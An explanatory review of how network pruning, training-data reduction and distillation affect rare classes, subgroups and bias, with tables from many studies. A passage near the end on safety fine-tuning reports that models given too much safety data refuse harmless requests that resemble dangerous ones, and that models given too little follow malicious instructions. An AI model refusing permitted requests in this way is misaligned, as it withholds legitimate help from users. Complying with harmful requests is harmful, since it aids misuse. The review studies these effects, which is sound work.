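Some of these changes don't come from compression. Storing weights in 16 bits hardly alters a network's outputs, yet the label changed for 2,019 of the 50,000 images. Most of those changes presumably come from differences between two separately trained sets of networks. Only the increase beyond about 2,000 is good evidence that pruning has an effect.

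The original networks labelled 76.8% of all test images correctly, but only 26.2% of the PIEs found at 30% sparsity and 39.8% of those found at 90%. Light pruning thus mostly changed answers that were already wrong, while heavy pruning also changed answers on images that the original networks classified more accurately.

Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to look at 1,230 images without telling them which were PIEs. The volunteers found the official label wrong or impossible to confirm for 20% of the PIEs and 9% of the other images. More of the PIEs contained several objects (59%, compared with 40% of the others). The two groups differed most in how often they required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab (44% of the PIEs and 9% of the others). Visible corruption, such as blur, was about equally common in both groups. Many of the label changes caused by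 pruning were therefore between two defensible labels, such as "paddle" and "canoe" for a picture of both.

Pruning reduced accuracy more on images that experimenters had deliberately corrupted than on clean ones. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by about 5% of its original value on clean images, by 8% on brightened images and by 40% on images with impulse noise (randomly altered pixels). All three tests used the same classes, so the extra loss comes from inputs that look unlike the training images.

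### Blond hair and the majority label

ImageNet has no majority class for errors to drift toward. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, used photographs of celebrities and a single question, whether the person has blond hair. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%, so "not blond" is by far the more common answer. They pruned the networks to as much as 99% sparsity and broke down the errors by sex and age. At 95% sparsity, the error rates changed as follows:

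| Group | Others labelled "blond" (false positives) | Blond people missed (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.73% → 3.08% | 22.03% → 29.57% |
| Men | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.65% → 67.92% |
| Women | 4.12% → 4.39% | 19.09% → 26.78% |
| Older people | 3.18% → 4.32% | 24.47% → 33.13% |
| Younger people | 2.59% → 2.67% | 21.35% → 28.57% |

The overall rates imply that about 13% of the test faces were blond. Per 1,000 faces, the pruned networks therefore missed about ten more blond people and wrongly labelled three more non-blond people "blond". The net shift is 0.7 percentage points toward the majority answer, "not blond".

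Hooker and colleagues emphasise that false positives rose by 49.5% for men and only 6.3% for women. These are relative changes from very low rates, and the rise for men is less than half a percentage point. Total errors rose by 0.6 points for men and 1.8 points for women, so which sex appears worse off depends on the scale. Older people fared worse than younger people on both scales, with their error rate rising by 2.1 points compared with 1.1.

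The drift toward "not blond" also reverses among men, whom the pruned networks labelled "blond" more often. The rates imply that, among 1,000 men, these networks missed about one more blond man but wrongly labelled four or five more men "blond". Among 1,000 women, they missed about 16 more blond women and wrongly labelled only two more women "blond". Pruned networks may have relied less on a person's apparent sex as a clue to hair colour. Noise could also explain the result for men, because the test contained about 42 other men for each blond one, so even a small rate of flipped labels among them would add more "blond" labels than are lost by missing blond men.

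### A regression over 120,000 networks

Paganini (2020), in *Prune Responsibly*, looked for the same effects across many datasets and methods at once. The study covers 120,906 networks of four designs, which Paganini pruned with seven techniques, removing a fifth of the remaining weights up to 20 times. A regression then predicted the accuracy for each class from sparsity, the class's accuracy before pruning and several other properties. Two of its terms are

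+1.24 · (class share − average share) − 0.024 · image entropy.

If one class in a ten-class task supplies 5% of the training images instead of 10%, the regression predicts that its accuracy after pruning will be 6.2 percentage points lower than that of an average class with the same accuracy before pruning. Image entropy measures how varied the pixel values are and is a rough proxy for the complexity of a class. One additional bit of entropy lowers the predicted accuracy by 2.4 points.

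Paganini's regression separates the effect of a class's rarity from the effect of low accuracy before pruning, which a simple comparison of classes doesn't do. But it has no interaction term between rarity and sparsity, so it estimates one average penalty for rare classes across all levels of pruning and can't show whether the penalty grows as more weights are removed. Most of the datasets also have classes of nearly equal size, so much of the evidence on rarity probably comes from one dataset of handwritten characters, whose 62 classes are unequal in size.

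A smaller experiment in the same paper used handwritten digits labeled by writer. Pruning 98.6% of the weights lowered accuracy from about 97% to 78%. Accuracy fell about equally across groups of writers, such as high-school students and government employees, but on one person's digits it fell from 100% to 47.7%. The slant of a person's handwriting had almost no overall relation to accuracy before pruning, but afterwards accuracy was lower for people whose digits were more slanted. A pruned network can therefore fail on unusual examples even when they belong to a common class.

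### Gaps between equally common classes

In *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, Good, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested whether pruning makes weak classes weaker and strong classes stronger, an effect they call intensification. To rule out rarity as a cause, they used datasets whose classes are equally common.

Their measure starts from the recall balance of a class, its recall minus the network's overall accuracy. They divide this by the accuracy:

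b = (recall − accuracy) / accuracy.

In their example, a network has 80% accuracy, with 90% recall for class X and 70% for class Y, so b is +1/8 for X and −1/8 for Y. Pruning lowers the accuracy to 60% and the recalls to 70% and 50%, so b becomes +1/6 and −1/6, each 4/3 of its earlier value.

With more than two classes, the factors differ. Good and colleagues therefore plot b after pruning against b before pruning, with one point per class, and fit a line through the origin. Its slope is

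α = Σ(b before · b after) / Σ(b before)².

Pruning has widened the relative gaps between classes if the slope is above 1 and narrowed them if it is below 1. Classes far from the average get the most weight because the ratio is unstable when b starts close to zero. The line needs no intercept because the values of b sum to zero when all classes are equally common.

In the example, X and Y are 20 points apart both before and after pruning, and α is 4/3 only because accuracy fell. Multiplying α by the new accuracy and dividing by the old one gives the ratio of the new gap to the old one in percentage points, which is 4/3 · 60/80 = 1.

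For each combination of network and dataset, Good and colleagues trained 30 networks, pruned them to between 50% and 98% sparsity, and trained them further. When they removed weights by size or by effect on the loss, the slope tended to lie below 1 at low sparsity and above 1 at high sparsity. An additional experiment used ten networks and the "lottery ticket" method, which prunes a network, resets the surviving weights to their starting values and trains again. The last column converts the slopes into gaps in percentage points:

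| Weights removed | Accuracy | Slope α | Gap in points, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | | 1.00 |
| 74% | 85.9% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 91% | 84.6% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 96% | 81.1% | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| 99% | 66.9% | 1.91 | 1.49 |

At the highest sparsity, a class that began 6 points below average would end about 9 points below. The gap therefore widens in percentage points, so the widening is not just a result of dividing by a lower accuracy.

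The cause of the narrowing at moderate sparsity is less certain. With another method, CHIP, Good and colleagues found a slope of 0.52 after removing 43% of the weights, but accuracy also rose from 88.6% to 93.4%. That gain of almost five points probably came from the additional training rather than the removal alone, and the training may also have helped the weak classes catch up. A fairer comparison would give the original networks the same extra training.

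Pruning made recall more uneven across classes in small networks, which had less capacity to spare. At 98% sparsity, the standard deviation of recall across classes rose from about 6 to 18 points in 20-layer networks and from about 6 to 12 in 110-layer networks. The paper's conclusion associates intensification with larger models, but its tests and tables point to smaller ones. Harder datasets generally had steeper slopes too.

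Removing weights at random produced a different failure. The variance of recall across ten classes rose from 0.004 to between 0.13 and 0.23. A network with perfect recall on two classes and none on the other eight would have a variance of 0.16, so these networks seem to have given a few labels to most images. The slopes were negative, so the labels they gave most often weren't the ones on which the original networks did best. A badly damaged network can apparently default to a few labels even when all classes are equally common, but those labels can't be predicted from the original recalls.

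### Networks with few weights and little added bias

Pruning a large share of a network does not always make it more biased. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh used the same celebrity photographs to train networks to predict 40 attributes at once, such as wavy hair or a pointed nose. Average accuracy was 90.4% for the full networks, 91.3% with 95% of the weights removed and 91.5% with 99% removed. Hooker and colleagues had seen accuracy on these photographs decline by the time 90% of the weights were removed. Iofinova and colleagues credit the difference to training for longer and ranking weights across the whole network instead of within each layer.

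The main measure, bias amplification, is how strongly a network exaggerates a link between an attribute and a group. For example, if women make up 70% of people with wavy hair but 75% of those the network labels as having it, the bias amplification is 0.05. Bias amplification rose only slightly up to 90–95% sparsity and more clearly above that.

For each attribute, Iofinova and colleagues also divided the number of times a network predicted the less common value by the number of examples that had that value. The ratio averaged 0.90 for the full networks and 0.81 for networks at 99.5% sparsity. If 200 of 1,000 people have an attribute, a network would label 180 people as having it at the first ratio and 162 at the second. The sparsest networks thus erred more toward the common value, even though they were slightly more accurate than the full networks.

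The networks' confidence helps to explain this lean. At 99.5% sparsity, the share of uncertain predictions (probabilities between 10% and 90%) roughly doubled, but the predicted probabilities became more accurate. The average gap between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers shrank from 5.4 to 1.3 percentage points. As in the log-odds example with fading evidence, such a network seldom gives a rare attribute more than a 50% chance, so it seldom predicts it.

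Iofinova and colleagues adjusted the decision threshold for each attribute until the share of positive predictions matched the attribute's true frequency. This nearly eliminated bias amplification up to 90% sparsity, even though the adjustment used no information about sex or age. Much of the added bias therefore came from poorly placed thresholds.

Networks trained to predict only one attribute were already strongly biased before pruning. For "oval face", they predicted the less common value 0.52 times as often as it occurred, compared with 0.84 for the jointly trained networks. Their bias amplification for sex was also higher for the two attributes reported, at 0.15 against 0.04 for "oval face" and 0.11 against 0.03 for "big nose". Pruning changed the single-attribute networks' figures little. Training on many attributes may force a network to learn a richer description of a face, and extreme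 pruning removes that advantage.

### Rare diseases

Class frequencies differ much more in medical images. Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, studied two collections of chest X-rays in which an image can show several diseases. They trained 30 networks on each collection and then set the smallest weights to zero without further training.

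They measured average precision, which is higher when images with a disease rank nearer the top in the network's scores for that disease. Moving a decision threshold doesn't change this ranking. A fall in average precision therefore means that the network has lost information about the disease that adjusting the threshold, as in the celebrity study, couldn't restore.

Average performance first fell significantly at 65% sparsity in one collection and 60% in the other. For each disease, Holste and colleagues noted the sparsity at which average precision had lost 20% of its original value. This sparsity's rank correlation with disease frequency was 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other, where 1 would mean that rarer diseases always failed earlier. Frequency also correlated at 0.75 with the relative change at 95% sparsity in both collections.

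Part of that second correlation follows from using average precision as the measure. A network that ranks images at random has an average precision close to the disease's share of the images. In the test images from one collection, 38% have the label "no finding" and 0.26% have the rarest label. If a network starts with an average precision of 0.70 for "no finding" and 0.10 for the rare disease, and pruning reduces it to ranking at random, the first score falls by only about 46% while the second falls by 97%. The correlation with the first 20% loss is less affected, because few classes are near their random-ranking score at that point.

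Holste and colleagues also adapted PIEs to X-rays, defining them as the 5% of images on which pruned and original networks agreed least about the ranking of diseases. The five rarest diseases appeared 3 to 15 times as often in PIEs as in the other images, and four or more diseases appeared together 3.2 times as often. Six radiologists rated 240 images and found the PIEs somewhat harder to diagnose, but the differences were not statistically significant.

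Classifier performance on diseases that often occur together declined in similar ways under pruning, even when one disease was much rarer. Pneumomediastinum, or air in the space between the lungs, is much rarer than emphysema, but performance on the two declined far more similarly than their frequencies alone would predict. Pruning may do less harm to the recognition of a rare disease when the network recognises it partly through features that it also uses for a common one.

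Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, tested whether this pattern depends on the pruning method. They used one of the X-ray collections, with 507 training images of the most common class for each image of the rarest, and a set of skin lesions with a ratio of 54 to 1. They pruned two network designs to as much as 95% sparsity with four methods:

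- Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights.
- SNIP removes weights whose product with the gradient is small, because changing them should barely affect the loss.
- GraSP tries to preserve the gradients that the network needs for later training.
- Random pruning ignores the weights' importance.

With all four methods, rarer classes generally lost performance earlier and lost more of it, although some classes did not follow this pattern. SNIP preserved the rare classes best overall. Magnitude pruning did well until it collapsed at high sparsity, and random pruning damaged both common and rare classes even at low sparsity.

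The ranking of the methods has a serious confound. Khalid and colleagues applied SNIP and GraSP before training on the medical images, so those networks could adapt to their missing weights. They applied magnitude and random pruning to trained networks and did not train them further. SNIP may have done better because its networks were trained after pruning, rather than because of which weights it removed. The relation between frequency and damage is better supported because it appears under both procedures.

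Their measurements at 95% sparsity also suggest how a default answer could arise. In the ResNet-50 X-ray network, magnitude pruning left most internal features active, with only 3.4% near zero, compared with 58.4% in the original. But the share of near-zero gradients rose from 29.2% to 100.0%, meaning that the class score hardly responded to changes in those features. If the score no longer depends on the features, the constants in the last layer determine the answer, much as Kang and colleagues propose for unfamiliar inputs. Khalid and colleagues didn't test whether the pruned networks gave the same output for every image, so this remains an inference.

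### Text classifiers

Experiments on text classifiers suggest that class frequency matters less. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) pruned BERT, an early transformer language model, and BiLSTM, an older type of text network. They used eight pruning methods and four datasets and trained 30 networks for each setting.

Two of the datasets sort documents into 23 and 54 topics of unequal frequency. Tropeano and colleagues found PIEs in all topics, roughly in proportion to the number of documents, except for the most frequent topics. The PIEs were longer than other texts, used more difficult words, and were harder for both the original and pruned networks to classify. Many were also among the examples on which the networks made the largest errors during training.

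These results don't rule out a greater loss of recall for rare topics. A document can have several topics, and a change in the prediction for any one of them makes the document a PIE. A document about a rare topic and a common one would count toward both topics, even if the networks disagreed only about the common one.

The heaviest pruning produced more disagreement. Several methods changed BERT's collective answer for 50% of film reviews, which have two possible labels, and 66% of sentence pairs, which have three. If the labels were equally common, a network that gave every text the same label would disagree with an accurate original about this often. Random guessing would produce similar figures, so a count of disagreements can't distinguish the two.

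### When extra capacity hurts the minority

The experiments so far suggest that spare weights protect unusual examples, but Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found conditions under which additional weights harm such examples. Their tasks included telling waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, and recognising blond hair when the data contain few blond men. To help the small groups, they counted those groups' errors more heavily during training.

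Larger networks then had better average accuracy but made more errors on the worst-off group. Sagawa and colleagues explain that a large network can classify most birds by their background and memorise the few exceptions, but memorising doesn't help it classify new exceptions. A network too small to memorise them has to learn more about the bird itself. With ordinary training, which gives every image the same weight, the worst-off group did badly regardless of network size.

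This is consistent with the pruning results. A small network trained from the start may never learn to rely on the shortcut, while a large network that has been pruned can keep the shortcut and lose the exceptions it had memorised. Pruning during training is an intermediate case. Iofinova and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding a yellow square to, or removing the colour from, most training images with a chosen attribute and few of the others. All the networks came to rely on it, and sparsity strengthened that reliance only slightly for some attributes.

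### Rarity or difficulty

Difficulty predicts damage better than rarity does. On ImageNet and in the experiments by Good and colleagues, some classes were damaged far more than others although all were about equally common. In Good and colleagues' experiments, the most damaged classes were mostly those on which the original network was already weak. Iofinova and colleagues found something similar for bias. At the highest sparsities, the amount of bias in the full network explained 73% of the variation between attributes. These results fit the gradient and curvature bound, in which large errors and small margins expose a group to damage.

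Rarity often produces such errors and margins, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. The chest X-ray correlations don't control for the network's original performance, and the network may have failed early on a rare disease mainly because it had learned that disease poorly. Paganini's regression controls for starting accuracy and still shows a penalty for rare classes. Rarity therefore seems to add some risk of its own, but none of these pruning experiments changed a class's frequency while keeping its images the same.

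Rarity is more useful than difficulty for predicting which wrong label a model will give. Errors tended toward the more common label when the imbalance was large, as with blond hair and the other facial attributes. On ImageNet, where the classes were equally common, many predictions changed from one object to a similar one, and there was no sign that difficult examples defaulted to the same label.

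## Experiments that train on less data

Experimenters can make a class or subgroup rarer by removing some of its training examples, then retrain the network without removing any weights and test it on the same images as before. This separates the effect of rarity from the effect of lost capacity.

### Why a learner has to memorise single examples

A class usually contains many subgroups, some of them very rare. Photographs of birds, for example, show different species from different angles and in different settings, and some of these subgroups will appear only once in a training set. If such an example resembles nothing else in the data, a network can get its label right only by memorising it.

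Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, examines when memorising an example is worthwhile. With 50,000 training images, a subgroup that makes up one in 50,000 of all photographs appears once on average, and memorising its example can raise accuracy by 1/50,000. For an oddity that makes up one in five million photographs, the gain is a hundred times smaller. The learner has only one example in each case and can't tell which is useful, so it has to memorise both to benefit from the useful one.

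Feldman also derives the cost of not memorising:

added error ≥ τ · (expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong),

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is the frequency of a subgroup, n is the number of training examples, and E is an average over subgroups. A subgroup appears exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the average frequency of the subgroups that appear once.

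In Feldman's example, there are 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. τ is then about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. A learner that guesses their labels among ten classes gets nine in ten wrong, which adds 0.17 · 0.9 · 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to its error rate. Even the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15% in this example.

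The argument holds only when most labels are correct. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that memorising can make a model worse when many labels are wrong. The theory also predicts only which examples a model will get wrong, not which wrong labels it will give them.

### Dropping the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by measuring how much a network depends on each training example. They define memorisation as the chance that a network labels an example correctly after training with it, minus the chance after training without it. They define the influence of a training example on a test example as the same difference, but in the chance that the network labels the test example correctly.

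Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 100 classes and 500 training images per class. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, because leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs. Each image was therefore missing from the training data of about 30% of the networks. If the networks trained on a photograph label it correctly 95% of the time and the others 20%, its memorisation value is the difference, 0.75.

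About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, partly because the memorised images include mislabelled ones as well as rare but useful ones.

A narrower removal had a much more concentrated effect. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image strongly influenced a test image of the same class. They retrained without the training images in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set:

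| | All training images | Without the influential images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 10,000 test images | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs | 72.1% | 45.4% |

The 888 test images account for 2.4 of the 2.5 points of lost accuracy, and 774 of them depended strongly on only one training image. Some of the test images are near-duplicates of the training images they depended on, or come from the same series of photographs, which exaggerates the importance of rare subgroups. But such pairs mostly have influence values above 0.4, and more than 80% of all the pairs had lower values.

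Rare examples may also help with inputs that don't closely resemble them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that networks can combine features from memorised examples. If so, dropping these examples would also hurt performance on new combinations of their features.

### How a score changes the mix of classes

Data pruning methods, which remove selected training examples, usually begin by training a preliminary network and scoring each example by how difficult it seems. One common score, EL2N, is the distance between the network's probabilities and the correct answer. If a network gives a photograph probabilities of 70% for "wolf", 25% for "dog" and 5% for "fox", the score is √(0.3² + 0.25² + 0.05²) = 0.39 if the label is "wolf" and 1.21 if it is "fox". The "forgetting" score counts how often the network learns an example and later gets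 it wrong. Other scores measure how far an image lies from the centre of a cluster of similar images.

Whether to keep the easy or the hard examples depends on how much data there is. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) shows, in theory and experiments, that keeping the hardest examples works best when data is plentiful, because the network will learn the basics anyway. When data is scarce, keeping the easy examples works better because the network still needs them to learn the basics. The paper also reports that all the scores it tested for choosing ImageNet examples made class sizes more unequal and hurt performance, so its experiments partly rebalanced the classes. With that correction, a preliminary check found no substantial differences in how removing examples affected individual classes.

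*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) tested existing data-pruning methods without such a correction and found large differences in accuracy between classes. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the examples for which the probability of the correct label fluctuates most during training. Networks trained on those examples had some of the best average accuracy but very poor accuracy on their worst class. When the method kept 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed some classes entirely, and it tended to remove the most examples from classes on which a network trained on all the data already had low accuracy.

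A single difficulty cutoff for all classes can also eliminate a rare class. *Class-Proportional Coreset Selection for Difficulty-Separable Data* (Tsai, Zheng and Prakash, 2025) used a set of 2.8 million network traffic records, more than 80% of them harmless, and found that discarding the hardest 1% removed all 652 examples of one type of web attack. A classifier trained on the remaining data cannot learn that label, so it has to give these attacks another one.

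Tsai and colleagues instead gave each class a quota proportional to its size, with a guaranteed minimum, and applied the score only within classes. When they removed 99% of the examples from another traffic dataset, recall fell by 0.19 percentage points with quotas and by 4.11 points without them.

### Why balanced numbers may not be enough

Removing examples can change the prior odds in the log-odds classifier. If an engineer keeps a random quarter of the majority examples and a random three quarters of the rare ones, the ratio of majority to rare examples falls from 9:1 to 3:1. The constant part of the score drops from 2.20 to 1.10, and every prediction moves toward "rare".

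This works only if the removal is random within each class. Vysogorets and colleagues show this with two equally common classes that lie along a line. Class A is a narrow bell curve around −1, with standard deviation 0.5, and class B is a wider one around +1, with standard deviation 1. The boundary with the fewest total errors misclassifies 4.8% of A and 12.1% of B. Moving the boundary toward A can equalise the error rates at 9.1%. A classifier learns this fairer boundary if it trains on half as many examples of A as of B, drawn at random.

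The engineer could instead remove the easiest examples, those closest to each class's centre. This would also remove more of A than of B, but it would leave the examples near the boundary untouched, so the classifier would learn nearly the same boundary as before. This may explain why several methods that keep hard examples rarely improve accuracy on the worst class, even though they rightly remove more from the easy classes.

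Vysogorets and colleagues therefore set quotas by error rate and prune at random within classes. The share kept from class k is

dₖ = d · (1 − rₖ) / Z,

where d is the overall share to keep, rₖ is the class's recall in the preliminary network, and Z is the average error rate, weighted by class size. With two equally common classes, recalls of 90% and 70%, and half the data to keep, the quotas are 25% and 75%. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, keeping half the data in this way raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4%, but lowered average accuracy by almost 6 points.

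That exchange is deliberate. *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (2026) notes that quota methods typically optimise one fixed target, such as average recall or recall for the worst class. The engineer's choice of target therefore partly determines which classes do worse.

### Quotas when very little data remains

Hassan, Khare and Paik (2026), in *RCAP*, compared quotas with other methods at removal rates of up to 90%. Their own method, RCAP, selects new examples for every epoch, or pass through the selected data. The number it takes from each class is proportional to

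√(class share × total loss of the class).

If a majority class with 90% of the data and a rare class with 10% have the same total loss, RCAP gives the rare class 25% of the places. Within each class, it favours examples with a high loss.

The next table shows results for CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs in 13 groups ranging from 381 to 196,613 images. "DRoP quotas" are the error-based quotas of Vysogorets and colleagues. Hassan and colleagues call them MetriQ, the name used in an earlier version of the Vysogorets paper, *Robust Data Pruning* (2024). TDDS scores examples by their behaviour during training.

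| Training data | CIFAR-100: worst class | CIFAR-100: average | iNaturalist: worst class | iNaturalist: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 55.0% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 83.6% |
| Random tenth, new each epoch | 35.3% | 66.6% | 0.7% | 70.3% |
| Fixed tenth, TDDS | 5.3% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 63.2% |
| Fixed tenth, DRoP quotas | 11.0% | 30.0% | 65.1% | 78.3% |
| RCAP tenth, new each epoch | 48.3% | 70.9% | 68.5% | 83.0% |

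On iNaturalist, random selection reduced accuracy on the worst class to nearly zero, although the average stayed at 70%. Both kinds of quota prevented most of that loss. On CIFAR-100, where every class starts with 500 images, average accuracy fell to 30% with the fixed DRoP quotas because they removed images from the easier classes when there were few to spare. On ImageNet, accuracy on the worst class was zero with the DRoP quotas even when half the data was removed, compared with 20.7% for the full data.

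Unlike a network trained on a fixed tenth of the images, a network that gets a new tenth in each epoch sees far more than a tenth of them over the course of training. It also trains for fewer steps than a network with the full data, so the 0.7% for random selection probably reflects shorter training as well as missing images.

### Easy examples and shortcuts

Class quotas don't guarantee that a rare group within a class is kept. In the waterbird task, where the background is the shortcut, only 5% of the waterbirds in the training data appear on land. A network trained without these examples will tend to label a waterbird on land as a landbird, so its errors depend on the background rather than on which class is most common.

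Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied ten datasets with shortcuts of this kind. They balanced the classes as far as the data allowed and kept the number of training steps fixed, which avoids the confound of shorter training. When they kept 40% of the examples by EL2N score, accuracy on the worst group was:

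| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift (objects and backgrounds) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

Keeping the easiest examples was worse than random selection in nine of the ten datasets. Easy examples mostly agree with the shortcut, so keeping only those removes the counterexamples that would teach the network to ignore the shortcut. The exception was the celebrity photographs, where the three columns rank in the reverse of their order for waterbirds. Keeping the hardest examples beat random selection in six datasets, tied in one and lost in three.

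With very small subsets, the hardest examples stopped helping even though they contained the most exceptions to the shortcut. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested this on two datasets by choosing equal numbers of examples from each group, as far as possible. Choosing the hardest examples in each group gave accuracy on the worst group that was no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Mislabelled and very unusual images also get high difficulty scores, and a network can learn little from them. Discarding the highest-scoring 3% of examples improved results in several cases where the hardest examples had done especially badly.

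Scores based on how similar images look had less effect on the balance of groups in realistic datasets. They hardly distinguished exceptions from typical examples, so the shortcut was about as strong in subsets chosen using these scores as in a random subset.

### Filtering text before pretraining

Developers of language models often remove text because of its subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out texts related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 relevant documents. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the main pretraining set and 9.36% of a smaller set used in the final stage of pretraining.

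A second version used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage and removed only 4.96% of that stage's data. If the classifier was right, the word list had flagged almost as many harmless documents as relevant ones. A word list against insults could similarly remove harmless text in a dialect where some of those words are ordinary. It would also remove examples from which a model could learn to recognise abuse.

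All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, with the filtered ones repeating a little of their data to reach this total, so differences between them come from the content of the training data, not the amount. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%, and trained the unfiltered model until it reached about 50% on the public version of the test. The filtered models showed much less of this knowledge, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the hazardous material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining did.

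The multiple-choice scores show that the filtered models lacked knowledge, but not what a filtered chat model would say when asked about what it doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues did not fine-tune their models as assistants, so nobody had deliberately taught them to refuse. The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, so filtering had removed knowledge without making them unwilling to help.

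A chat model built on such a base might admit ignorance, refuse or invent an answer. In experiments by Kang, Wallace and colleagues, a few fine-tuning targets set the model's default response to all unfamiliar questions, which suggests that fine-tuning would decide which of these it does.

### Too little or too much safety data

The amount of safety data in fine-tuning can make a model too compliant or too cautious. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that several popular models whose fine-tuning had emphasised only helpfulness readily followed malicious instructions. Including a few hundred safety examples, 3% of the fine-tuning data, made LLaMA models substantially safer with little loss on standard tests of ability. With too many safety examples, the models also refused harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones.

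A model trained on too little safety data tends to comply with harmful requests, while too much makes it likely to refuse harmless ones. The extra refusals were of requests that looked dangerous, which fits a shifted decision boundary better than a tendency to refuse everything. Better safety examples might also help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which shifting the boundary alone doesn't do.

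The 3% figure is hard to apply to other models. Bianchi and colleagues' main example doesn't separate the effect of the share of safety examples from the effect of their number, so it doesn't show whether a fine-tuning set ten times as large would need a few hundred demonstrations or a few thousand. Later training could also strengthen or weaken what these examples taught.

The way developers shorten a fine-tuning set can affect how many refusals remain. If the set has 300 safety examples, keeping a random tenth of the set leaves only about 30, although their share stays the same. Keeping only the examples that score as difficult could remove even more, because refusals often use the same few phrases, which a model learns quickly. The image experiments make it plausible that this kind of selection could produce a more compliant model, but they don't test it on refusals.

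## Teacher-and-student experiments

Distillation differs from pruning and data reduction because the student learns from the teacher's outputs as well as from the correct labels. A student may therefore fail on rare cases because it is too small or saw too few of them, or because the teacher got them wrong. Telling these causes apart requires comparing the student with both the teacher and an identical network trained on the labels alone.

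The usual loss for one training example is

loss = (1 − α) · L(label) + α · L(teacher).

L(label) is the penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, L(teacher) is the penalty for departing from the teacher's probabilities, and α is the weight on the teacher. In the earlier photograph example, the teacher gives 70% for "wolf", 25% for "dog" and 5% for "fox". If the label is "wolf", the teacher's probabilities agree with it and add only that a dog is a more plausible mistake than a fox. But they conflict with the label if it is "fox". With α = 0.8, the student's combined target is then 56% wolf, 20% dog and 24% fox, so it learns to answer "wolf". "Fox" has the highest probability in the target only if α is below about 0.61.

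Engineers usually soften the teacher's probabilities with a temperature T. If zᵢ is the teacher's score for class i, the softened probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T).

| Temperature | Wolf | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| 10 | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| 40 | 34% | 33% | 32% |

Changing the temperature doesn't change the order in which the teacher ranks the classes. A moderate temperature makes the ranking of the wrong answers easier for the student to learn, but a very high temperature leaves the student almost nothing to learn.

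### Hard classes

In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) compared image classifiers trained with a teacher to classifiers trained only on the labels. In the main tests, the teacher and student had the same design and size, so any harm came from copying the teacher rather than from lost capacity. The tests used balanced datasets and imbalanced versions of them. In the imbalanced CIFAR sets, the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest.

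| Training data | Average accuracy, labels only → distilled | Hardest classes, labels only → distilled |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, balanced | 93.94% → 94.49% | 85.97% → 86.87% (worst class) |
| CIFAR-10, imbalanced | 75.97% → 77.89% | 60.33% → 64.73% (worst class) |
| CIFAR-100, balanced | 73.31% → 75.24% | 52.12% → 54.65% (worst 10) |
| CIFAR-100, imbalanced | 43.22% → 45.39% | 2.33% → 0.87% (worst 10) |
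| ImageNet, balanced | 76.38% → 76.35% | 23.64% → 22.02% (worst 10) |
| ImageNet, imbalanced | 45.41% → 45.98% | 1.39% → 1.10% (worst 100) |

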